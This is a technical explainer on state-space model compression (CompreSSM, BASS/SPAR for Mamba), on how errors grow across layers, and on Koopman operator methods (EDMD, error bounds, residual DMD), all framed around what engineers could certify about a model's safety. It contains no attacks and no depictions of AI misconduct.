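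CompreSSM, a method from Chahine and colleagues, shortens the state during training. It usually pauses training four times in the first tenth of the run. At each pause it computes a layer's Hankel values, keeps the fewest directions whose values make up a chosen share of the total, and resumes training with the shorter state. On CIFAR-10, a network whose layers shrank from 384 state variables to about 93 reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the full-size network and 81.8% for one that had 93 from the start. On tasks where accuracy hardly depended on state size, the method brought no such gain.

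Removing directions early in training makes sense only if those that matter little at first stay unimportant. A theorem by Hermann Weyl limits how much each Hankel singular value can change in one training step, but it does not guarantee that their order will hold over thousands of steps. Chahine and colleagues found that the order was mostly stable in their experiments, but they say they cannot guarantee it.

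Because the weights keep changing after each truncation, the truncation bound does not relate the finished network to a larger one. A safety argument may not need that relation, because the finished network is the one that runs. It has six layers of about 93 state variables each, or roughly 560 in total. An engineer analyzing it directly would still have to handle the nonlinear functions between the layers, but would have no reduction error to bound.

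### Averaging Mamba's matrices

Chahine and colleagues run Mamba on sample inputs, average its matrices, and compute Hankel values for the resulting fixed system. They use the averaged system only to choose which directions to keep. The reduced model still computes new matrices for every token, then restricts them to the chosen directions.

An average can describe such a layer poorly. Suppose one token in a hundred resets the state and the others leave it unchanged. The average value of A is 0.99, so the averaged layer loses about 63% of its content over 100 tokens. The real layer keeps all of its content until a reset token erases it.

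On the film reviews, CompreSSM cut Mamba's state from 128 variables per channel to about 12 while keeping accuracy competitive. Dropping directions at random worked about as well, though results varied more between runs, and Mamba's accuracy on this task depended only weakly on state size. The experiment shows that the task needs little state, but it is weak evidence that averaged Hankel values identify the right directions to keep.

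### Language models that lose their recall

A more demanding test comes from Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*. They reduced five trained Mamba-2 language models with between 130 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Each layer of Mamba-2 has several heads, and the state of a head is a matrix H with 128 columns:

next H = a × H + x × bᵀ, output = H × c

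Here x is the content to store, b sets the direction in which the head writes it, and c sets the direction in which the head reads. This omits a direct path from input to output that does not involve the state. x, b, c and the fading factor a all depend on the input. But a is a single number that multiplies the whole state, so an engineer can rotate the 128 directions into any other coordinates without changing the output.

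The BASS method estimates the two Gramians by averaging b × bᵀ and c × cᵀ over 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text, then keeps the directions in which the heads both write and read strongly. It needs no retraining, but the truncation bound does not apply, so only testing can show how much a cut reduces performance.

In the median head, a single direction carries between 87% and 93% of the energy of these states, depending on the model. This direction is close to the average of everything the head writes, so it holds a kind of running mean and little information about any particular text. If we ranked directions by energy alone, we would conclude that one or two out of 128 are enough for most heads.

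Shang and colleagues tested whether reduced models could still exactly reproduce a five-digit number placed in a 512-token text. They compared two ways of dividing the same total number of directions among layers. Uniform allocation gives every layer the same number. SPAR, their alternative, assigns directions one at a time to the layer where the next one most reduces the discarded Hankel energy. The table also shows perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

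| Share of state kept | Allocation | Five-digit recall across the five models | Average rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 76–93% | – |
| 50% | uniform | 26–82% | 4.2% |
| 50% | SPAR | 69–94% | 1.9% |
| 25% | uniform | 0–22% | 16.8% |
| 25% | SPAR | 43–85% | 6.9% |

Recall depends on very few layers. In the smallest model, which has 24, cutting layer 4 alone to eight directions lowered recall by 67 percentage points. The same cut lowered it by 45 points in layer 14, 34 in layer 10, and at most 5 in any other layer. These three layers have some of the flattest Hankel spectra in the model. Between 21% and 36% of their Hankel total lies beyond the 32nd direction, compared with about 3% in a typical layer. At an average of 32 directions per layer, SPAR allocates 98, 80 and 69 directions to them. When Shang and colleagues shuffled these allocations among the layers, recall fell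 to 3% or less in every model.

Perplexity barely reflects the loss of recall. Two allocations for the smallest model had perplexities of 29.2 and 28.7, a difference of 2%, yet one recalled the number in 8% of cases and the other in 52%. A safety engineer who accepted a reduced model because it predicted text well on average could miss that it had lost an ability.

No single allocation was best for every task. On LAMBADA, the largest model scored 70% with its full state. With a quarter of the state, it scored 46% under the uniform allocation and 36% under SPAR. SPAR-R, a variant that protects the layers that matter most for LAMBADA, raised the score to 60%, but five-digit recall fell from 83% to 71%. In the smallest model, recall fell from 43% to zero. An engineer has to decide which behaviour matters before choosing what to cut, as with the outputs of a linear system.

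Two further results limit what anyone could prove with these reduced states. The retained directions depend on the sample text, so a certificate written in those coordinates would be tied to one calibration run. With other samples, some of the weaker directions turned by as much as 90 degrees, although the overall loss in performance changed much less. The reduced states are also still large. The smallest model's full state takes up 18 megabytes, or about 4.7 million numbers. A quarter of the state is about 1.2 million numbers for that model and about 10 million for the largest.

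### From one layer to the whole network

Even where the truncation bound holds for each layer, it does not hold for the network, because a layer also passes on the errors it receives. Suppose each of 24 layers adds an error of at most d and multiplies any incoming error by at most 1.1. The total can reach 2.1d after two layers and 3.31d after three. After all 24 it can reach

d × (1.1²⁴ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 88d

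The first layer's error can grow to about 9d by the time it reaches the output, while the last layer adds only d. If each layer instead multiplied errors by 0.9, the total error would stay below 10d.

*Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models* (Gwak, Moon and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for removing one state variable. With size measured by energy, the change in the network's output is at most the variable's share of its own layer's gain, times the product of all the layers' gains, times the size of the input. For a network of 24 layers, each with a gain of 1.1, the bound for a variable that accounts for 1% of its layer's gain is about 10% of the size of the input.

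Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error*, bound the largest momentary error over a sequence of fixed length, which is closer to what a safety limit requires. Their layers have fixed matrices, and their outputs may include products of state variables. The bound adds up the errors of the layers after multiplying each by the factors of all later layers. For a sequence of L tokens, a layer's factor is

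1 + √L × (a measure of the layer's response and its inputs)

The 1 appears because each layer adds its output to its input, so errors in the input carry straight through. The second term can make the bound very loose. For a review of 4,096 characters, √L is 64. If the measure in brackets is only 0.1, the factor is 7.4, and five later layers can multiply an error by about 22,000. The normalisation step after each layer contributes a further factor.

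The bound is more useful as a guide to design. It implies that errors in early layers do the most harm, so Sakamoto and Sato give those layers larger states. On film reviews, they removed about 60% of the parameters without retraining and kept the original performance. In Shang and colleagues' models, the layers that carry recall are in the early and middle parts of the network, so the worst-case analysis only roughly matches what those models need.

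Text generation adds another source of error. The truncation bound applies only when both systems receive the same input, but each token a language model produces becomes part of its next input. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the reduced model produces. From then on, the full and reduced models receive different inputs, so the bound no longer applies.

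### A limit on any fixed-size state

Better reduction methods could lower some of these errors, but for certain tasks no short state is enough. A state of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b different pasts. To repeat any sequence of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a model has to distinguish 50,000^1,000 of them, which takes

1,000 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 15,600 bits

A reduced state of 32 numbers with 16 bits each holds 512 bits, enough for about 32 tokens. This limit applies to both linear and nonlinear dynamics, and adding weights to the network does not raise it because the weights do not change with the text.

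*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this limit for every model with a fixed-size state. If all sequences are equally likely, the chance of a perfect copy is less than the number of possible states divided by the number of possible sequences. For the 512-bit state and 1,000 tokens, this chance is below 2^−15,000.

Ordinary text is easier to store because much of it is predictable. The largest Mamba-2 model has a perplexity of 10.9 on Wikipedia text, or about 3.4 bits per token. An ideal code based on that model's predictions could store about 150 tokens of such text in 512 bits, on average. But passwords, account numbers and file names are hard to predict, and a mistake in one of them can matter a great deal.

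A model may fail to copy text even when its state is large enough to hold it. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They trained Mamba and transformer models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 50 letters. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually. The counting limit does not constrain a transformer in the same way, because its stored context grows with the text.

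A safety argument may need much less than an exact copy. Suppose the hazard is that a model reveals a password from earlier in a conversation. One bit can record whether a password has appeared, and until one has, that bit is enough to rule out the leak. After that, the bit does not determine whether the model will repeat the password. The engineer needs further state variables for that, and the counting argument does not show how many.

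## Fitting a linear model to nonlinear dynamics with the Koopman operator

Balanced truncation works best on linear systems, and only some recurrences in neural networks are linear. Koopman methods look for functions of a nonlinear system's state that evolve linearly. If a small set of such functions exists, engineers can apply the tools for linear systems to the nonlinear system.

### A nonlinear system with an exact linear description

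Take a system with two state variables:

next x = 0.9x, next y = 0.5y + x²

The square makes it nonlinear. Now track x² as a third quantity, s. Its next value is (0.9x)² = 0.81x², so

next x = 0.9x, next y = 0.5y + s, next s = 0.81s

These rules are linear, and a 3 × 3 matrix holds their coefficients. From x = 2 and y = 0, the original rules give y = 4 after one step and y = 0.5 × 4 + 1.8² = 5.24 after two. The linear rules start with s = 4 and give y = 4 and s = 3.24 after one step, then y = 0.5 × 4 + 3.24 = 5.24 after two. Both sets of rules give the same values at every later step too.

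The quantities x, y and x² are observable functions, which are functions of the state that someone tracks over time. In the 1930s the mathematician Bernard Koopman proposed studying systems through such functions. The Koopman operator K turns an observable function g into a new one, whose value at the present state is the value that g will have one step later:

(Kg)(state) = g(F(state))

For example, K turns y into 0.5y + x². K is linear even when the dynamics F are not, because the next value of g + h is the next value of g plus the next value of h. But K acts on a space of functions that usually has infinitely many dimensions. A matrix can replace K exactly only on a closed list of functions, meaning one where the next value of every function is a weighted sum of functions on the list.

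At each step, x is multiplied by 0.9, x² by 0.81, and y − x²/0.31 by 0.5. Functions that are only multiplied by a constant at each step are eigenfunctions of the operator, and the constants are their eigenvalues. In *Koopman operator theory*, a tutorial for control engineers, Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026) explain how to use eigenfunctions to determine a system's stability and find its invariant sets. Here all three eigenfunctions shrink toward zero, so every trajectory converges to (0, 0). The states with |x| ≤ 2 and |y − x²/0.31| ≤ 13 form an invariant set because neither absolute value can grow.

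The linear description has three variables where the original had two. Adding variables to make a system linear is often worthwhile, since linear systems with hundreds of variables are manageable. For a large network, though, the list of variables would have to be both closed and far shorter than the full state.

### A small change that prevents closure

Change the first rule to next x = 0.9x + 0.1x². The next value of x² is then

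(0.9x + 0.1x²)² = 0.81x² + 0.18x³ + 0.01x⁴

The list now needs x³ and x⁴. The next value of x⁴ contains x⁸, whose next value contains x¹⁶, and so on. No finite list of powers that includes x is closed.

An engineer might keep x, y and x² anyway and drop the higher powers. From x = 0.5 this shortened model works well, giving 0.448 after two steps when the true value is 0.450. From x = 2 it fails badly, and tests near 0.5 would not have revealed this. The true x grows whenever it is above 1 and reaches 110 after ten steps. In the shortened model, x rises to 2.3, falls to 1.7 by the tenth step, and then decays to zero.

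The shortened model also becomes inconsistent. One step after x = 2, it has x = 2.2 and s = 3.24, although s should equal x², which is 4.84. Mezić and colleagues describe a remedy called reprojection, which takes x from the model every few steps and recomputes the other functions from it. If the engineer recomputes s at every step, this model follows the true x exactly. But recomputing s means squaring x, which makes the procedure nonlinear again, so the linear tools no longer apply.

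### Fitting the matrix from data

For a trained network or a complicated machine, nobody can work out the matrix by hand. Extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD) estimates it by least squares:

1. Choose a list of functions, called the dictionary. It should include the state variables, or at least whatever defines the hazard.
2. Collect pairs of successive states, from a simulation or from recordings of the real system.
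3. Evaluate every function at both states of each pair. Put the values for the earlier states in the columns of a matrix X and those for the later states in the columns of a matrix Y.
4. Find the matrix K that makes KX as close as possible to Y in total squared error. If XXᵀ has an inverse, the answer is K = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.
5. To predict, evaluate the functions at the present state and multiply by K once for each step ahead.
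6. Read the state back from the result. If x is in the dictionary, its predicted value is simply one of the entries.

In the closed example, least squares recovers all nine coefficients exactly from three pairs, whose starting states are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Llamazares-Elias, Llamazares-Elias and colleagues (2024) prove in *Data-driven approximation of Koopman operators and generators* that recovery is exact for any closed dictionary if the measurements are exact and the samples are varied enough to tell its functions apart. Noise biases the ordinary estimate, and they correct this bias by splitting the evaluations into two batches. Noise should matter less for a network running on a computer, where engineers can record the internal values directly.

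### Choosing the functions

Polynomials are easy to read and sometimes exact, as in the first example, but their number grows quickly with the number of state variables. The compressed image classifier described earlier had about 560 state variables, which give 157,641 polynomial terms of degree two or less, so the EDMD matrix would have about 25 billion entries.

They can also be far from closed. Mezić and colleagues compared three dictionaries on the Duffing oscillator, a simple mechanical system with two stable resting states. With 25 pairs of states, polynomials up to degree four had the lowest average error one step ahead but predicted long trajectories poorly. With more data and larger dictionaries, the errors of wave-shaped and bump-shaped functions fell and then levelled off. As the degree of the polynomials rose, the linear model fitted their next values less and less accurately,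 and eventually its one-step predictions got worse too.

Kernel EDMD builds the dictionary from the data. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two states are, and each sample adds one function to the dictionary, which measures that sample's similarity to the current state. The engineer chooses a kernel, which also determines how smooth the functions are, instead of designing the dictionary by hand. But the matrix has one row per sample, so computing time grows with the cube of the number of samples. Approximations extend the method to millions of samples.

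A learned encoder is a neural network that computes the functions itself. Its training rewards functions that evolve linearly, so it may find a compact list that no person would have thought of. Training also has to reward recovering the state, or at least the hazard, because a constant function evolves linearly but carries no information. The standard error bounds assume that the dictionary was fixed in advance, so to use them, an engineer should fit the final matrix to pairs that were not used to train the encoder.

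Adding functions to a dictionary can increase its error. Mezić and colleagues give an example with two state variables, in which x₁ shrinks by a tenth each step and x₂ depends on both. The list 1, x₁, x₁² is closed, so its error is zero, but it contains no information about x₂. With x₂ added, the worst relative error for any combination of the functions is 4.8%. Also adding x₂² raises this error to 82.3%, because the list can't express the next value of x₂². If the hazard concerns x₂, the engineer can't use the closed list and has to accept some error.

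### Estimation error and projection error

An EDMD model can be wrong because the data are finite or because the dictionary is not closed. The rule next x = 0.9x + 0.1x² shows both effects when the dictionary contains only x. EDMD then fits a single coefficient a such that next x ≈ a × x. With unlimited samples spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fit gives a = 0.975.

With two samples, at 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted coefficient is 0.936. Its difference from 0.975, 0.039, is estimation error, which more data removes. But even the coefficient 0.975 is wrong at most states. At x = 1 it predicts 0.975, while the true next value is 1. This 0.025 gap is projection error, which remains however many samples are used. Llamazares-Elias and colleagues prove that, in general, EDMD converges to the projection of the Koopman operator onto the dictionary as samples accumulate. This projection is the best approximation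 of the operator within the dictionary. EDMD converges to the operator itself only if the dictionary is closed.

The best approximation depends on where the samples come from. If they cover only the states from 0 to 0.5, the coefficient is 0.9375 instead of 0.975. Two engineers with unlimited data from the same system can therefore get different models.

The error splits the same way for learned encoders. *Scaling Law of Neural Koopman Operators* (2026) bounds the total error by the sum of a sampling error and a projection error, and studies how these depend on the number of samples and the number of functions the encoder computes.

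All these errors concern one step. *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (2026) gives error bounds for predictions many steps ahead, and engineers can compute these bounds from data. One version multiplies errors by the largest one-step amplification at each step. If that amplification is 1.1, the factor after 50 steps is 117. Many systems amplify much less than that over 50 steps, so a second version uses the amplification over the whole period and is often tighter.

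### How much data the estimate needs

Nüske, Peitz and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-data error bounds for Koopman-based prediction and control*, calculate how many samples make the estimation error small. For a fixed dictionary of N functions, the error in the matrix stays below a small ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least about

constant × N² / (δ × ε²)

The constant depends on the dictionary and on how much its functions vary. This formula applies to independent samples drawn either from a bounded region that the system never leaves or from a distribution that the dynamics preserve. A similar formula holds for successive states from a single long run if the influence of the starting state fades exponentially. Because ε is squared, making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as much data.

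High confidence is expensive under this formula: going from a 1% chance of failure to one in a million takes 10,000 times as many samples. Philipp, Schaller and colleagues (2024), in *Variance representations and convergence rates for data-driven approximations of Koopman operators*, improve on this. With m independent samples, they show that the chance of an error above ε is at most

c₁ × exp(−c₂ × m × ε²)

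where c₁ and c₂ are constants. If c₁ is near 1, the same gain in confidence now takes only three times the data. The price of accuracy has not changed, since ε is still squared.

Recording one long run is often easier than restarting a system from independent states. For random systems, Philipp and colleagues obtain the square-root rate from such a run under a weaker condition, which concerns the operator's eigenvalues. The constant in that rate becomes large when a system stays in one regime for a long time before switching to another, because a run of ordinary length may never include a switch. A rare regime might be the one a safety engineer worries about. For some deterministic systems, one long run does better than the square-root rate. Philipp and colleagues saw this in a simulated equation for chaotic flames, while a model of protein folding followed the usual rate.

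Both results require a run that keeps returning to all the relevant states in stable proportions. The first example has no such run because its trajectories all settle at (0, 0). Even a million steps of one run would include only a few informative steps.

*Finite-Data Error Bounds for Approximating the Koopman Operator* (Fassler, Morris and colleagues, 2026) connects the two kinds of error. For a fixed dictionary and independent samples, it also gets the square-root rate, but the main term of its bound contains the projection error as a factor. That term therefore vanishes when the dictionary is closed, which fits the exact recovery from three pairs above. A nearly closed dictionary reduces both the projection error and the amount of data needed for the estimate.

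They also prove a faster rate for a special case. If the dynamics are analytic (smooth enough for a power series to describe them around every point) and the dictionary of polynomials grows with the data, the total error can fall faster than any fixed inverse power of the sample size. This total includes projection error, because the growing dictionary reduces it. The samples must come from one of two particular distributions on a box. The theorem shows that suitable polynomials exist but does not specify which ones.

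Sparsity can also reduce the amount of data needed. In the Lorenz-96 model, a standard test case from weather research, each variable depends on only a few others. With ten variables, a version of EDMD that favours matrices with few non-zero entries needed 420 samples to reach an accuracy that took ordinary EDMD about 100,000.

### Error on average and error at every state

Apart from special cases, these guarantees concern the error averaged over the data distribution. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, then at most 1% of the states drawn from that distribution have an error above 0.1. The bound does not identify those states, and it does not cover states that the distribution never produces. The tank argument needed a bound at every step, including steps that start from unusual states.

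A closed dictionary avoids the problem, because without projection error a bound on the matrix gives a bound at each state. For dictionaries that are not closed, kernel EDMD offers the most direct route. Mezić and colleagues summarise bounds for certain kernels of adjustable smoothness k. In simplified form, the error in predicting an observable function g one step ahead is, at every state in the region, at most

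C × h^(k + 1/2) × (size of g)

Here h is the greatest distance from any state in the region to its nearest sample. A related bound shrinks to zero as the state approaches a sample, which helps prove that a controller makes the system settle at a chosen point.

This is the kind of statement a certificate needs, and it has no failure probability, but its conditions are hard to meet. With d state variables, the dynamics need more than (d + 1)/2 + k bounded derivatives. A network of ReLU units, a common type whose output has a kink at zero, generally lacks even a first derivative at some points. The constant C depends on how large the derivatives of the dynamics are, so the engineer needs to know more about the dynamics than samples alone can show.

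Filling the gaps also takes more data with each added dimension. When k = 1, a tenfold gain in accuracy requires gaps about 4.6 times smaller. With evenly spread samples, that takes about 22 times as much data for two state variables and 4.6 million times as much for ten. Smoother kernels reduce these numbers, but only if the dynamics are correspondingly smooth. The grid methods for reachability have the same problem.

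Olguín, Osses and Ramírez (2025), in *Improved error bounds for Koopman operator and reconstructed trajectories approximations*, claim a stronger result, the square-root rate for kernel EDMD with high probability, but their proof doesn't establish it. The proof assumes that a certain operator never shrinks a function by more than some fixed factor. No such factor exists, because they also show that the operator has eigenvalues approaching zero, which means it shrinks the matching eigenfunctions by arbitrarily large factors.

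### Systems with inputs

So far nothing has acted on the system from outside. The tank had an inflow, and a safety argument has to cover every permitted one. The natural extension of the linear model is

next z = Az + Bu, state = Cz

where z is the list of function values and u is the input. With such a model, an engineer could apply balanced truncation or compute an invariant set with linear methods.

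Whether it exists depends on where the input enters. In the first example, let u act on y, so that next y = 0.5y + x² + u. The list x, y, x² still works, with u added to one row. Now let u act on x instead, so that next x = 0.9x + u. Then

next x² = 0.81x² + 1.8xu + u²

The product xu and the square u² do not fit the linear form. Adding functions of x and y to the list cannot fix this, because both terms contain the input u.

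Shang, Haseli and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems*, determine exactly when a finite linear model exists. After a linear change of coordinates, the state has to split into two parts:

next v = Mv + g(w) + Du, next w = h(w)

M and D are fixed matrices. The input u affects only v, whose evolution is linear in v and u. All the nonlinearity is in w, which evolves independently of v and u. There must also be a finite closed list of functions of w that includes w and g(w). In the version of the example that works, v is y, w is x and g(w) is x². The theorem assumes that the permitted states form an open, convex set, that the permitted inputs form an open set, and that every permitted state can follow from some state and input. It also requires a linear formula for recovering the state. It is an open question what a nonlinear formula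 would allow.

The proof uses the fact that in a linear model, the state after any number of steps depends on the inputs only through a weighted sum with fixed weights. The system next x = x² + u passes this test for one step and fails it for two, because x is then

x⁴ + 2x²u₀ + u₀² + u₁

where u₀ and u₁ are the two inputs. Even an infinite list of functions does not give this system an exact linear model.

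For systems without inputs, larger dictionaries and more data can, under suitable conditions, bring the error over a fixed number of steps as close to zero as desired. But Shang, Haseli and colleagues show that a system with inputs has no arbitrarily accurate linear model unless it has an exact one. In the example where u acts on x, the value of y two steps later contains u². If u can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the best straight-line approximation to u² is off by 0.5 for some inputs. So every linear model of this kind, whatever its dictionary, mispredicts y two steps ahead by at least about 0.5 for some input.

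It therefore helps to know which case applies before collecting data. Shang, Haseli and colleagues provide a symbolic procedure for checking whether a system's equations have the required split. If they don't, part of the error comes from the system itself, and the engineer has to allow for it in the safety margin. If they do, better functions may reduce the error.

The alternative is a matrix that depends on the input. In the example that failed, the list 1, x, y, x² is closed for every fixed u, because the matrix can use 1.8u as the coefficient of x and u² as the coefficient of the constant 1. Mezić and colleagues explain that any list closed under every constant input leads to a model of this form, next z = A(u)z. For continuous-time systems whose inputs enter linearly, Nüske and colleagues build such a model from one fit without input and one fit for each input held constant, and they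 extend their sampling bounds to the combined model. Engineers can model a much larger class of systems this way, but without a single fixed matrix they lose the standard bound of balanced truncation, as with Mamba layers.

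## Detecting when a Koopman model is wrong

A Koopman model can fit its data well and still describe the system wrongly. An assessor can detect some of these errors using the fitted model and new data, but others do not show up in the data. Most of the theory concerns systems with no input or a constant one.

### Several resting states

The system x' = x − x³, where x' is the rate of change of x, rests at −1, 0 and 1. It can store one bit, because x approaches 1 from any positive start and −1 from any negative start. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, prove that no finite list of continuous functions of x can evolve linearly and together determine x.

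A trajectory that starts at 0.001 ends at 1, while one that starts at 0 stays at 0, so the gap between them grows from 0.001 to 1. Starting closer to 0 makes the growth factor arbitrarily large. Bounded trajectories in a finite-dimensional linear system cannot separate like this, because the gap between them can grow by at most a fixed factor.

Let F(x) be the values of the functions at x. The functions are continuous, so F(0.001) is close to F(0), and the linear trajectories from these two points must stay close forever. But the trajectory from F(0) never moves, while the one from F(0.001) approaches F(1). Repeating the argument with starting points ever closer to 0 gives F(0) = F(1), and the same argument from the negative side gives F(0) = F(−1). Once the system has settled, the functions therefore have the same values whichever bit it stored.

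The theorem covers any connected region where trajectories stay bounded and settle into at least two, but at most countably many, separate resting states, cycles or other limiting patterns. The Duffing oscillator and the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, both meet these conditions. The theorem's conclusion can fail when they are not met. Liu and colleagues cite a smooth system with two resting states and some unbounded trajectories that has a continuous linear description.

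Leaving out the single state 0 also changes the answer, because it splits the region in two. The function y = 1/x² − 1 then obeys y' = −2y exactly. It shows how far x is from rest but not on which side of 0 it lies, so the engineer adds s, the sign of x, which never changes along a trajectory:

s' = 0, y' = −2y, x = s/√(1 + y)

These two numbers describe the system exactly everywhere except at 0, but s jumps there. A measurement error of 0.001 near 0 can give s the wrong sign, and because s never changes, the model never corrects it. For a similar system with the same three resting states, Liu and colleagues construct a discontinuous description that includes 0, but one of its variables grows forever while x settles.

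Pan and Duraisamy (2023), in *On the lifting and reconstruction of nonlinear systems with multiple invariant sets*, use the same device more generally. Their indicator functions equal 1 in one basin of attraction (the starting states that lead to the same resting state) and 0 elsewhere. If each basin has its own finite closed list of functions, with a linear formula for the state, then multiplying each list by its indicator joins them into one linear model that recovers the state almost everywhere. The exceptions lie on the boundaries between basins. A safety engineer has most reason to check these boundaries, because a small disturbance there decides which resting state the system reaches.

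Learned encoders face the same problem. Liu and colleagues show that a continuous encoder that separates the resting states cannot fit the data exactly once the samples are dense enough in the region and close enough in time. An assessor can check which failure is likely by evaluating the encoder at known resting states. If the values nearly coincide, the model no longer distinguishes the states. If they differ, its linear predictions probably fail somewhere near a basin boundary. Fitting a separate model in each basin avoids the problem but requires a reliable way to identify which basin the system is in.

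### False and missing eigenvalues

Koopman eigenvalues show which quantities fade, persist or oscillate, so a developer may offer them as evidence that a system is stable. But a matrix fitted to approximate the Koopman operator K has eigenvalues whether or not they are also eigenvalues of K. They should be compared with the spectrum of K, the set of numbers λ for which K − λ has no bounded inverse. This set includes the eigenvalues of K but, unlike the spectrum of a matrix, can include other numbers too.

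Spectral pollution means that false eigenvalues persist as the dictionary grows. Spectral invisibility means that the fitted eigenvalues never approach some part of the true spectrum. Both happen in a simple example, where a strip of random signs, +1 or −1, is endless in both directions and moves one place to the left at each step. The dictionary contains the signs at 100 neighbouring places, g₁ to g₁₀₀. One step later, place 1 shows the sign that was at place 2, so Kg₁ = g₂, and so on up to Kg₁₀₀ = g₁₀₁, which is not in the dictionary. The signs are independent, so the least-squares prediction of g₁₀₁ is zero.

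Every eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is 0, and a dictionary of a million places gives the same result. The strip only moves, so nothing dies out, but an assessor who trusted these eigenvalues would conclude that every quantity does. The true spectrum is the whole circle |λ| = 1, so the fit misses all of it and reports a value that isn't on it. The same model predicts g₁ perfectly for 99 steps, so good short-run predictions do not validate the eigenvalues.

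Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024), in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, applied EDMD to the Duffing oscillator, two chaotic systems, a heartbeat recording and sea-surface heights. In each case, EDMD produced spurious eigenvalues and did not converge as the dictionary grew. It did work on a periodic flow past a cylinder.

### The residual test

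Residual dynamic mode decomposition (residual DMD) checks each eigenvalue separately. Colbrook and Townsend (2021) introduced it in *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems*. The basic version has five steps:

1. Fit a matrix K to pairs of successive states by EDMD.
2. Compute each eigenvalue λ of K, with weights w such that wᵀK = λwᵀ. The weights combine the dictionary into one function g, which should be multiplied by λ at each step if the model is right.
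3. Evaluate g at both states of every pair and compute the residual.
4. Discard the eigenvalue and its function if the residual exceeds a chosen tolerance ε.
5. Rebuild the predictions from the functions that remain.

The residual is the relative error in the eigenvalue equation:

residual = √( Σ |g(next) − λ × g(now)|² / Σ |g(now)|² )

On the strip, the model pairs the eigenvalue λ = 0 with the function g₁₀₀. It predicts that the function's next value is 0, but the true next value is g₁₀₁, which is always +1 or −1. The residual is therefore 1, and any tolerance below 1 removes this eigenvalue. Calculating the residual requires one more matrix product but no measurements beyond those used for EDMD.

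The residual test can miss a bad model if the dictionary is too large. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022) point out in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* that with as many independent functions as pairs, the matrix reproduces every pair exactly and all residuals are zero, however bad the model. Kernel EDMD has one function per sample, so it has this problem unless the engineer shortens its dictionary. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke recommend using one data set to choose a smaller dictionary and a second, larger data set to compute the residuals.

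Discarding spurious eigenvalues can improve predictions. In monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko found 17 reliable eigenvalues among many spurious ones. The reliable ones included those for the yearly cycle and for a slow decline with a decay time of 233 months. The researchers also used error bounds to prune models that forecast where there would be open water. For forecasts more than one month ahead, the pruned models were more accurate than both IceNet, a deep-learning system, and a leading physical model.

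### What a small residual certifies

With unlimited, suitably sampled data, every eigenvalue that passes the test lies in the operator's ε-pseudospectrum, the set of numbers that can enter the spectrum if the operator changes by at most ε. If the system is reversible and preserves volume, every number in this set is within ε of the true spectrum.

For other systems, the nearest true eigenvalue can differ from the estimate by much more than the residual. The matrix with rows (0.5, 100) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, but replacing the 0 with 0.0016 produces an eigenvalue of 0.9. So even with a residual of 0.0016, a supposed eigenvalue of 0.9 could be false, and the quantity it describes could eventually fade much faster.

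The residual ε also determines how long a prediction can be trusted. If the operator never increases the average size of a function and |λ| is at most 1, then the error in predicting g after n steps is at most nε times the size of g. With a residual of 0.01, this bound is 0.1 after ten steps. After 100 steps it is 1, which is useless because the error could be as large as g itself.

The residual is an average over the sampled states, and a model with a small residual can still make large errors over many steps. For the rule next x = 0.9x + 0.1x², the earlier fit with only x in the dictionary gave an eigenvalue of 0.975 and a residual of 0.019. A system that starts at x = 1 stays there forever, but the model predicts that x will fall to 0.08 after 100 steps.

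The test also does not establish that the surviving functions carry any information about the hazard, since a constant function always passes. It checks only the eigenvalues that the fit produced, so it cannot find missing ones. On the strip, it discards every candidate.

A second procedure looks for the missing part of the spectrum. The engineer lays a grid over possible values of λ and, at each point, searches the dictionary for the function with the smallest residual. On the strip, the smallest residual is about 0.03 all around the circle |λ| = 1, which is the true spectrum, when the dictionary has 100 functions, and it falls to 0.003 with 1,000. At the false eigenvalue, λ = 0, it remains 1. Colbrook and Townsend prove that this procedure converges if the engineer first lets the amount of data grow without limit and then does the same with the size of the dictionary.

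Whether an eigenvalue counts as "true" depends on which functions the engineer allows. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (Herwig, Colbrook and colleagues, 2025) studies a map of the circle whose eigenvalues are known exactly in one space of functions. EDMD with 41 wave-shaped functions reproduced these eigenvalues almost perfectly, but the usual residuals did not support them, because the matching Koopman eigenfunctions are too rough to have the finite average square that the usual test requires. When Herwig and colleagues measured the size of functions differently, the residuals confirmed the same eigenvalues.

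They also derive a residual for kernel methods. A large value shows that a candidate is false, but a small value does not prove it genuine. An assessor therefore needs to know which residual a developer calculated and how that residual measures the size of a function.

### Chaos and continuous spectra

The strip's only exact eigenfunctions at |λ| = 1 are constants, although its spectrum includes the whole unit circle. This is a continuous spectrum, which is typical of chaotic systems. For example, the only Koopman eigenvalue of the Lorenz system on its attractor is 1.

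A finite matrix has only eigenvalues, so it replaces the continuous range with isolated points. Each mode of such a model grows, fades or oscillates regularly, and a finite sum of steady oscillations keeps returning close to its earlier values. A chaotic signal neither fades nor repeats in this way, so a finite list of modes can follow it only for a while. A longer list may follow it for longer, but not indefinitely. A sign of a continuous range is that, as the dictionary grows, the smallest residual keeps falling along a whole arc of the circle rather than near a few isolated points.

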